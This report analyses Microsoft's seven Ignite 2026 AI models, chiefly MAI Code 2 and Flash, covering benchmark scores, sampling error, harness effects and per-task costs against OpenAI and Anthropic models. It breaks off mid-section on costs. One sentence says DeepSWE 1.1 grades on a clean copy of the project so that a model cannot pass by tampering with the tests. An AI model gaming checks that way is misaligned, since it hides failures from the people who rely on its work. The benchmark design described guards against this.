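# Microsoft's seven AI models from Ignite 2026: abilities, prices and strategy

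## How Microsoft came to build its own models, and what it announced

On 17 November 2026, at its Ignite conference in San Francisco, Microsoft released seven AI models of its own. Together they write software, look for security flaws, draw images, hold spoken conversations, transcribe medical speech and make routine decisions inside other programs. Mustafa Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI (MAI), announced the models, and most of their names begin with "MAI". For years Microsoft had built its AI products mainly on models from OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker in which it holds a large stake. It now sells its own models alongside OpenAI's and presents them as the cheaper choice.

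In its launch post, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft argued that customers wanted models cheap enough to run around the clock on real engineering work. Their spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, was climbing steeply. Microsoft claimed that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. The security model was the only one that Microsoft said both outperformed a leading OpenAI model, on a single benchmark, and cost less.

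The two coding models had the widest release. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the Copilot coding assistant, put them in ten places at once, from the Visual Studio Code editor to its phone app (GitHub, 2026). *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) described the MAI models as a family within Microsoft Foundry, the cloud service where companies use models and build their own software on them.

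| Model | Job | Where customers could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Harder programming: deep debugging, changes across many files, reasoning about a whole codebase | GitHub Copilot, on the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Everyday programming: explaining code, small edits, routine fixes | GitHub Copilot, on the same plans and also Free and Student |
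| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finding vulnerabilities in large codebases | Selected customers only |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Generating images from text | Microsoft Foundry |
| MAI Realtime 1 | Live conversation, speech in and speech out | Microsoft Foundry |
| A medical transcription model | Turning medical speech into text | Microsoft Foundry |
| Decision-1.1 | Quick choices inside software, such as routing or classifying a request, each with a confidence score | General release |

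The last of these, Decision-1.1, is only partly in-house. Dotson reported that Microsoft adapted it from Gemma 4, a Google model.

### Tokens, agents and pass rates

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Developers charge by the token, usually more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is one of the models Microsoft chose for comparison. It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. A job that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 therefore costs $1, with 80 cents for the reading and 20 cents for the writing. Resending text the model has already processed costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of $4.

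The price of a job depends on more than the price per token, partly because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, ran the same long prompt through Anthropic's newest small model and its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. The prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens with the new model. Because Anthropic had cut the input price from $1 to 10 cents per million tokens, the prompt cost about an eighth of what it had before, rather than the tenth a buyer would expect from the price list alone.

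The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft announced in June 2026, has a window of 256,000 tokens, or very roughly 190,000 English words. That is longer than most novels but much shorter than a large company's codebase, so a model working on such a codebase has to choose which files to read. Using more of the window can also raise the rate charged. Willison noted that Haiku 5.5's rates rise fivefold beyond 100,000 tokens.

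An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on the results. Given a bug report, a coding agent might search the project for the faulty function, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Tasks can be very long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code to a new form in less than a day. Agents also increase token bills, because the model usually has to reread the earlier steps at each new step.

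A model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools and carries out its steps, such as running tests and returning the error message. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool is a harness. A model may do better in one harness than in another, for example because one shows it the relevant files sooner, so a benchmark score depends partly on the harness.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how many tokens a model may use to think before it answers. Willison's standing test asks a model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort, it took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much, at the same price per token. How much one model costs relative to another therefore depends on the effort settings of both.

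A pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes correctly. When Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to shorten the loading times of a web application, the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, a pass rate of 97.5%. Companies often turn two pass rates into a ratio, which hides the rates themselves. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model with "98% of the quality" of its rival might solve 49 tasks to the rival's 50, or 88 to the rival's 90. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model with unattended work.

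### From OpenAI's models to its own

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It supplied the computing power for OpenAI's work through its Azure cloud, and built GitHub Copilot and then its wider range of Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. The deal gave Microsoft early access to leading models but made it depend on another company for the core of its products. The contract also barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

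A new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 removed that restriction. Microsoft could now pursue general intelligence alone or with other partners, and it kept rights to use OpenAI's models into 2032. Because it had years of access left, Microsoft did not need to replace those models right away and could build ones that were good enough for particular jobs and cheap to run. In November 2025 Suleyman set up a "superintelligence team" inside Microsoft AI, and this team produced the models that followed.

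Microsoft now competes with Anthropic as well as OpenAI, though both are its suppliers. On 9 November 2026, eight days before Ignite, GitHub began selling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Copilot at Anthropic's list price (GitHub, 2026). Azure customers can also use Anthropic's models. The Japanese news report *Claude Opus 5.5登場 Fable 5.1並みの性能をOpus 5より40%安価に* (Impress Watch, 2026) named Azure among the clouds that would carry Opus 5.5. Microsoft thus depends on Anthropic for some of its products' abilities and earns money by distributing Anthropic's models, but it also advertises MAI Code 2 as a replacement for one of them at a twentieth of the price.

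Microsoft has a commercial reason to build its own models, because it can set their prices, whereas Anthropic sets the price when Copilot sells Fable 5.2. Microsoft also owns the data centres that run its models, which Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) gave as the reason it could charge developers less. In the June keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman added a hardware argument, claiming a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt from running MAI models on Maia 200, a chip Microsoft designs.

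Microsoft's ownership of GitHub may also help its models, though the evidence is mixed. GitHub turns new MAI models on by default for business customers, unless an administrator has decided otherwise. Claude Fable 5.2 is off for the same customers until an administrator turns it on, according to GitHub's weekly release notes (GitHub, 2026). But the OpenAI models added in November are also on by default, and Fable 5.2 is the only one of the three that requires customers to allow data retention, for Anthropic's safety checks, which could explain its setting without any favouritism. The difference in plans is easier to interpret, as MAI Code 2 comes with the Pro plan, while Fable 5.2 is available only from the next plan up, Pro+.

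### The first family, June 2026

Microsoft had already launched seven models once that year. On 2 June, at its Build developer conference, Suleyman presented MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash, two image models, a transcription model and two voice models. Windows Central pointed out that several of the seven were variants of one another. Microsoft dropped the hyphens from its model names in November.

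The leading model was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. It is a mixture of experts, a model made of many parts, only some of which run for any given token. The parts that run contain 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and this "active" count largely determines what each token costs to produce. Suleyman classed the model as medium-sized.

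Microsoft's main claim for MAI-Thinking-1 concerned SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks from real projects. In its official post on the conference, Microsoft (2026) said the model matched the coding ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026). The support for this claim is thin. A footnote to the keynote gives MAI-Thinking-1's score as 52.8%, but neither the keynote nor the official post gives a score for Opus 4.6 for comparison. Suleyman's wording was a little softer. He put the model "right alongside" Opus 4.6 and added that it needed plenty more work on real-world coding tasks before going into production.

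SWE-Bench Pro also seems to be a poor guide to how strong a model is in general. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model from the same launch, scored 51% on it, within two points of the flagship, though Suleyman said it has just 5 billion parameters. (The 51% came from Microsoft's internal test system, with a harness.) On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97%. Human raters from the firm Surge, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred it overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model than Opus.

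Microsoft emphasized how it had trained the model as much as the model's scores. It had used "zero distillation", meaning that it had not trained the model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up with a stronger competitor. A developer can also train a distilled model further by other means until it outperforms its teacher, although Windows Central suggested that this was impossible. Windows Central also suggested that Microsoft's models have original architectures because they were not distilled, but distillation concerns what a model learns from, whatever its design. Suleyman's reason for avoiding it was legal and commercial. He said the model had learned from clean, commercially licensed data, so a company could put it into production without worrying about where its abilities came from. That matters to a bank or a hospital, but it has no direct bearing on how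 good the model is.

At first, MAI-Thinking-1 was available only in private preview on Foundry, and MAI-Code-1-Flash only to about 10% of individual Visual Studio Code users. In November, by contrast, both new coding models became generally available in Copilot on the day they were announced.

In early September Microsoft opened public previews of MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, a higher-quality image generator, and MAI-Voice-2-Flash, one of the voice models from June. AI Founders' *Microsoft’s In-House AI Models Cut Costs Up to 89% Versus OpenAI* (2026) remarked that Microsoft was now undercutting OpenAI, in which it holds a major stake. The 89% is an upper limit, and the short item does not explain how the figure was calculated. In October Microsoft released Decision-1, the predecessor of the decision model in the November group. By Ignite, its transcription line had also moved from version 1.5 to version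 2.

None of the seven new models replaced MAI-Thinking-1, which was still the reasoning model on Microsoft AI's website on launch day. The November models are specialists, and Microsoft made a correspondingly narrower case for them. In June Suleyman had talked about "humanist superintelligence", data provenance and letting customers reshape the models, with low cost as one attraction among several, but in November Microsoft put low cost first. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026), the post on the coding models, includes the phrase "everyday coding at scalable prices" in its title.

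### The rival models and their dates

Microsoft compared its coding and security models with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates matter because new versions now come out within weeks of each other.

| Rival model | Developer | Microsoft model compared with it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | In use by September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | MAI Code 2 | Between September and mid-November 2026 |
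| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | MAI Code 2 Flash | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | MAI Code 2 | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | MAI Code 2 Flash | 7 October 2026 |

The range for GPT-6.1 Sol is inferred from its version number. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol was on sale by 17 November.

These were recent models. At the launch, Opus 5.5 was eight weeks old and Haiku 5.5 almost six, whereas Opus 4.6 was about four months old when Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with it in June. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are demanding comparisons for a company that has chosen to trail the leading labs by about six months. Opus 5.5 is especially demanding because Anthropic rates it equal on most work to Fable 5.1, which had been Anthropic's top general model until shortly before.

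Still, newer models were available. Claude Fable 5.2 had been in Copilot since 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon joined it the same week. On the day of the launch, GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) announced the successors to two of the five models in Microsoft's comparisons. GitHub reported that in early testing, GPT-6.2 Sol had caught nearly twice as many real problems in code review as GPT-6.1 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had finished agentic coding tasks with noticeably fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra.

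It is hard to tell how far this dates Microsoft's figures. A model that catches twice as many faults when reviewing code won't necessarily solve many more programming tasks. The saving in tokens matters more to a launch about price, because a rival that needs fewer tokens for a task becomes cheaper even if its list price stays the same. The figure of "98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol" was already a comparison with the previous version when Microsoft published it, though Microsoft could hardly have rerun all its benchmarks against models that appeared on the same day. As GitHub's rollout proceeded, a developer on the Pro+ plan would find MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.2 Sol in the same menu.

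## MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash: how well they write code

MAI Code 2 is the stronger of the two coding models that Microsoft released at Ignite. Microsoft AI recommends it for deep debugging, changes across many files, taking code into production and building user interfaces. MAI Code 2 Flash is for small, routine jobs. Both can work as agents.

Developers currently get both models through Copilot, where GitHub bills by usage. Microsoft also plans to offer MAI Code 2 through five other services, including OpenRouter and Vercel, but has given no dates, according to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2*.

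TrustList also reports a limit missing from the headline claims: Microsoft has not yet tuned the models for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work for very long stretches. Long unattended jobs, such as the 680,000-line conversion that a tester gave Claude Opus 5.5, are one reason companies pay for the most expensive models. So Microsoft is offering MAI Code 2 as a replacement for Opus 5.5 in everyday programming, but not for the longest and hardest work.

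### What the four benchmarks test

Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 with its rivals on four public benchmarks, all of them the work of outside organisations.

DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote each task from scratch, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the solutions in its training data, whereas it may have seen solutions to tasks taken from a project's public history. The model works alone without internet access and passes if a checking program finds that the finished code behaves correctly. The tasks are long. Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort averaged 88 steps and 119,000 tokens of output per task on the leaderboard Datacurve published in June with *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). Version 1.1 moved grading to a clean copy of the project,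 which makes it harder for a model to pass by tampering with the tests.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on tasks at the command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes all of that task's tests. Vaughan (2026) notes that version 2.1 limits a model's time, whereas the previous version limited its number of turns. The change helps models that think for a long time and act rarely, though they can still run out of time.

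SWE-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, covers the work that surrounds a code change. It has 284 tasks (Siegel, 2026, *SWE Atlas is Complete*). Some are questions about how a complex codebase works, and answering them requires reasoning across many files and watching how the software behaves when it runs, according to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*. The others involve writing new tests or refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

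FrontierCode v1.1 measures whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept a model's change. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and the maintainers wrote the marking criteria. The code has to work, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists clean style and respect for the project's conventions among the things that count. Some criteria are "blockers", which means that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines a pass as a solution that clears every blocker. It also defines a score, which grades the quality of the passing solutions and gives the rest zero, so a model's score can never be higher than its pass rate. Microsoft presumably bases its claim that MAI Code 2 writes changes that maintainers would merge on this benchmark.

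### How MAI Code 2 scored

Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, set out Microsoft's pass rates benchmark by benchmark.

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

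GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%.

Microsoft says MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Opus 5.5. This figure is the ratio of their average scores: 63.2 divided by 65.3 is 96.8%, which Microsoft rounded down. It also rounded down the ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 98.6% to 98%.

MAI Code 2's average pass rate is 96% of Opus 5.5's, but the gap varies widely by benchmark. Its pass rate is 106% of Opus 5.5's on DeepSWE, 107% on Terminal-Bench, 93% on FrontierCode and only 75% on SWE-Atlas. Without SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would be ahead, with an average of 69.9% against 67.9%. A buyer who sees only the 96% figure would wrongly expect a model that is slightly worse at everything.

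Microsoft also weights each benchmark equally, although SWE-Atlas has more tasks than DeepSWE and FrontierCode combined. Assuming Microsoft ran all the tasks, weighting each task equally would have put MAI Code 2 further behind. The best weighting for a company depends on how much of its work resembles each benchmark.

The weak result on SWE-Atlas is awkward because Microsoft and GitHub both recommend MAI Code 2 for reasoning about a whole codebase, which SWE-Atlas tests more directly than the other three benchmarks do. Aleinikov concluded that the model can't simply replace Opus 5.5 on complex tasks of this kind. A possible explanation is that the best models on SWE-Atlas explore a codebase at length and run the software repeatedly before they answer, whereas GitHub promotes MAI Code 2 for focused responses and less back and forth. A model that has learned to finish quickly may stop exploring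 too soon. Counting how many files each model opens could test this guess.

MAI Code 2 is a big advance on Microsoft's earlier coding models. It scores 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card*, from August, reports 62.9% for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and 51.7% for June's MAI-Code-1-Flash. Both earlier models were lightweight, so the gain partly reflects a more ambitious product.

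### Which differences could be chance

On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, a lead of 4.2 points is about five tasks. If Datacurve had written a different set of 113 tasks with the same overall difficulty, each model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. The usual estimate of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For MAI Code 2, p = 0.732 and n = 113, so the estimated error is 4.2 points, the same as the lead.

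Opus 5.5's score also has a sampling error. If the two models' errors were independent, the error in the difference between their scores would be about 6 points. It is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and an easy set would have raised both scores. Still, MAI Code 2's lead of 4.2 points is weak evidence that it is better at this kind of work.

Microsoft seems to have run DeepSWE more than once, since no whole number of tasks out of 113 comes to 73.2%. Repeated runs even out the variation between attempts, but they don't make up for the small number of tasks.

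The 4-point deficit on FrontierCode is no more certain. Cognition's main results use the hardest 100 of the benchmark's 150 tasks, so the sampling error for one model is between 4 and 5 points. The lead on Terminal-Bench is a little more certain, because scores on the benchmark's own leaderboard have margins of error of only about 2 points. If Microsoft ran all 284 SWE-Atlas tasks, the error in the difference is at most about 4 points, so the 14.4-point gap is far too large to be luck.

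An average over four benchmarks of this size has a sampling error of about 2 points. The averages of MAI Code 2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 are all within 2.1 points of each other, so we can't tell from Microsoft's test which of the three is best overall.

### The same harness for every model

Microsoft ran all the models in its own harness, the Copilot command-line tool, at maximum reasoning effort and without subagents, which are extra copies of a model that an agent can start to work on parts of a job. Because every model used the same harness, any difference in the results comes from the models or from how well they suit that harness. This is also the comparison Copilot customers need, since they would use Opus 5.5 in Copilot too.

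It is less helpful for everyone else. Microsoft could develop MAI Code 2 with Copilot in mind, while Anthropic has its own harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI has Codex CLI. Models often score higher in their own developer's harness. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the benchmark's makers. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for codebase questions, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness.

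The effect can be much larger. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models did better in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, by margins that ran from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. It doesn't always favour the maker, though. The same study measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% in Terminus 2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. (Both are higher than the 52.8% on which Microsoft based its claim in June that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's figure is very close to it.)

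MAI Code 2's leads of 4.2 and 5.9 points are about as large as the difference a change of harness ordinarily makes. The Terminal-Bench result in particular looks odd. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on that benchmark in late May, using Claude Code, yet the newer Opus 5.5 scored 78.7% in Microsoft's test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%, and Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work. If Opus 5.5 can score close to 91%, Microsoft's test conditions lowered its score by more than ten points, and MAI Code 2 would trail it on Terminal-Bench. Six of the seven models in Cognition's September table scored higher than MAI Code 2's 84.6%.

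GitHub has published some evidence that Copilot's harness doesn't hold models back. It ran the same models in Copilot and in other companies' harnesses, at least five times for each pairing, and reported that Copilot never completed fewer tasks than a competitor. GitHub was testing its own product, but if the finding also holds for Opus 5.5, something other than the harness held the model back. It could be the reasoning setting, because Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task and a model that thinks as long as it can may not finish. Even without such a limit, maximum effort isn't always the best setting. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, Cognition got its best result from Opus 5.5 at medium effort.

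On the other benchmarks, Microsoft's results for Opus 5.5 are close to those others report for it or similar models. Its 69.0% on DeepSWE is slightly above the 67.4% that Cognition lists for Fable 5.1. On FrontierCode 1.1, Microsoft reports 56.0% and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports 54.6%, although Cognition's figure is a score and Microsoft's may be a simple pass rate. MAI Code 2's DeepSWE result is also plausible. It would rank just below GPT-6 Astra, which has 74.1% on Datacurve's leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

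Opus 5.5 also leads on SWE-Atlas outside Microsoft's harness. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it scored highest of eight models on the codebase questions, with 77.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored lowest, with 61.3%. If its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was similarly weak at such questions, that may explain how MAI Code 2 came within a point of GPT-6.1 Sol's average despite doing poorly on SWE-Atlas itself.

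Ruling out subagents probably lowered the rivals' scores a little. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without subagents and 91.9% with them, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Subagents also use more tokens, so there is some reason to leave them out of a test meant to compare prices.

### Older and newer versions of the benchmarks

Regardless of Microsoft's harness, strong models now score so close together on three of the four benchmarks that a small gap is weak evidence of how they will do on harder work. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, three weeks before Ignite, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those of version 1.1. Cognition scored the same models on both versions.

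| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 scored 92% as high as Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, but only 53% as high on the harder version 2.0. MAI Code 2's pass rate on version 1.1 is 93% of Opus 5.5's. Nobody seems to have published its result on version 2.0, so it is unclear whether it would fall as far behind Opus 5.5 as SWE-2 did. Cognition has an interest in promoting its new benchmark, but the comparison is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Cognition's own model, SWE-2.

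Version 2.0 adds a stronger test of thoroughness. If a developer reports a bug in one part of a program, and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part that the developer didn't mention, Cognition expects a good agent to find and fix both. Professional programmers do this routinely, so the harder benchmark also tests skills that an everyday coding model needs.

The pattern repeats on DeepSWE 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two benchmarks where MAI Code 2 beat Opus 5.5. Meta reported 78.8% for Muse Wonder on DeepSWE 1.1, nearly ten points more than Opus 5.5 got in Microsoft's test, but Muse Wonder scored about half as much as Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0. In Cognition's September table, SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder version, SWE-2 fell to 27.3% and Fable 5.1 to 55.8%. Terminal-Bench 4 was in use more than two months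 before Microsoft's launch.

MAI Code 2's lead over Opus 5.5 on these older versions is poor evidence that it would also lead, or even come close, on harder tasks. That doesn't make it a weak model, and a company whose programmers mostly need moderately hard changes like those in DeepSWE may never notice a gap on harder ones.

### MAI Code 2 Flash

Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 Flash with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on three of the four benchmarks. 吴 (2026) reported the averages in *微软编程 AI 模型*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews. Flash passed 61.0% of the tasks, GPT-6 Luna 55.1% and Haiku 5.5 53.9%. Microsoft AI was more cautious in its main launch post, which described Flash as matching Luna.

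These margins, of 5.9 and 7.1 points, are larger than any gap between the averages of the bigger models, and sampling error would not easily explain them. The evidence that Flash beats its named rivals is therefore stronger than the evidence that MAI Code 2 matches its rivals, at least inside Copilot. The doubts about the harness apply here too.

The missing benchmark is FrontierCode, the only one of the four that tests whether maintainers would accept the code. The gap matters because Microsoft recommends the model for high-volume routine fixes. A fix that works but ignores a project's conventions still takes a reviewer's time, and a cheap, fast model may produce a great many fixes to review.

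Flash's average leaves out FrontierCode, so it isn't comparable with the 63.2% for MAI Code 2. On the same three benchmarks, MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% and Opus 5.5 averages 68.4%, which puts Flash 6 points behind MAI Code 2 and about 7 behind Opus 5.5. The latter gap is surprisingly small, given that Flash is a lightweight model for small edits and Opus 5.5 is one of Anthropic's strongest. Flash may be very good for its class, but the benchmarks or test conditions may also understate the differences between models.

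### The front-end vote

Microsoft also had 258 annotators compare user interfaces built by MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred MAI Code 2's work 64% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*.

If there were no real difference between the models, the result would be about 50%. If each annotator voted once, the sampling error is 3 points, so a result of 64% is very unlikely to be luck. Several votes per person would change the calculation, but probably not enough to overturn the result.

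It is less clear how far this result generalises. Microsoft tuned MAI Code 2 for dashboards and data visualisations, so the vote would favour it if many of the test interfaces were of that kind. People looking at a finished interface also can't easily tell whether its code is sound or easy to change, so they may like a dashboard that shows the wrong totals. The vote is good evidence that people prefer the look and feel of MAI Code 2's interfaces to those of GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft did not report a similar vote against Opus 5.5.

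### Independent tests and developers' reports

No independent benchmark results for either model seem to have appeared in the weeks after the launch. Aleinikov wrote on 19 November that Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, had not yet added MAI Code 2 to its index. TrustList looked for an outside test and found none. Cognition's comparison of eight models on 24 November included new ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not MAI Code 2.

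This may be because testers usually connect a model to a harness of their choice, which is hard while Microsoft offers MAI Code 2 mainly inside Copilot. The promised release on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, should make this easier. Until then, outsiders with a Copilot plan could try to repeat Microsoft's test, since they have access to both the command-line tool and the benchmarks.

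The launch drew more than 500 points and 330 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to Aleinikov, who found engineers there cautious until Artificial Analysis had tested the model. Aleinikov's review relies on Microsoft's figures. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, interprets the launch as a bet that development teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than the strongest model for every job. Spcnet.it's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an Italian guide for companies that want to enable or block the models, presents them as a way to depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic. These sources assess Microsoft's offer, but none reports how the models performed over a week of real work.

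The most concrete accounts of use come from customers whom Microsoft quotes on its product page. A 5G network operator says that its custom version of Flash outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol on standard network analysis at a fiftieth of the cost. A developer of automated-driving software trained Flash further on the company's past corrections under MISRA, a coding standard for reliable software in cars. Flash then produced a fix that was ready to merge in 44% of the cases where people had needed to rework fixes from the leading models the company already used.

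Both customers were using versions of Flash adapted to their own work, so their results are weak evidence about the model that Copilot users get. For the 44% figure, the company chose cases in which the leading models had already failed, and almost any other competent model would get some of those right. Judging whether Flash was better overall would also require knowing how often it failed where the leading models had succeeded. The figure does support using Flash for a second attempt before a person steps in, at what the company says is less than a tenth of the cost.

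## What a coding task costs: Microsoft's price comparison worked through

Microsoft's price claims use cost per task, the average bill for one attempt at a benchmark task. 吴 reported that across the four benchmarks in Microsoft's test, an attempt cost 30.9 cents with MAI Code 2, 76.1 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 with Claude Opus 5.5. MAI Code 2 therefore cost "about 40%" as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and "5%" as much as Claude Opus 5.5, the percentages given in the launch post. MAI Code 2 Flash cost 5.2 cents, but on only three of the benchmarks, so its figure isn't comparable.

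A temporary discount halves both Microsoft figures. The models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use, which affects the cost of a task almost as much as the price per token does.

### From tokens to dollars

GitHub charges separate prices for fresh input, which the model reads for the first time, for cached input, which it has already processed in the same job, and for output, which includes the text it writes while thinking. With prices per million tokens, the bill for a task is:

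cost = (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ 1,000,000

GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists the rates for the two larger rivals. The rates for MAI Code 2 come from Spcnet.it and a Korean news report, *코파일럿 MAI Code 2, 비용 40%에 GPT-6.1 Sol 성능 98%…할인가 기준* (송, 2026).

| Model | Fresh input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.50 | uncertain | $2.50 |
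| MAI Code 2, list price | $1.00 | uncertain | $5.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Cached input costs very little per token, but agents use a great deal of it. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results. By the end it has written 20,000 tokens and read 88,000 for the first time, including its own output when the harness sends it back. It has also reread 1.87 million tokens of earlier text. Its total input is therefore near the top of the range of 400,000 to 2 million tokens that wombatech's *AI Coding Costs (2026)* gives for a single coding task.

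At GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, this job costs 18 cents for fresh input, 19 cents for cached input and 20 cents for output, or about 56 cents in all. If cached input cost as much as fresh input, the bill would be $4.12. (The sum leaves out a charge for storing text in the cache, which GitHub also lists for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models.)

A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task if it takes more steps, uses more reasoning or has a higher cached rate. Opus 5.5 shows how much the cached rate matters. Anthropic cut input and output prices by 20% from Opus 5, but said typical work would cost about 40% less because the new model also needs fewer tokens, according to Franzen. Anthropic also cut the cached rate from 50 to 20 cents. In the 40-step example, the new rates alone reduce the bill by 40%, from $1.88 to $1.13.

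Shorter answers don't always save money either, as GitHub engineers Kristensen and Klicius (2026) point out in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*. In the example, cutting 500 tokens of output saves half a cent at Sol's rates, but if the omission leads to one more step late in the job, rereading the earlier text costs almost a cent.

### Separating price from token use

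Every rate for Opus 5.5 is exactly twice the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Opus 5.5 would have cost $1.52 per task if the two models had used the same number of tokens. It cost $6.31, so it apparently used about four times as many tokens as Sol, weighted by price. This estimate doesn't depend on Microsoft's own prices, but it assumes that Microsoft applied the standard rates. Some of the difference may come from how each model splits text into tokens.

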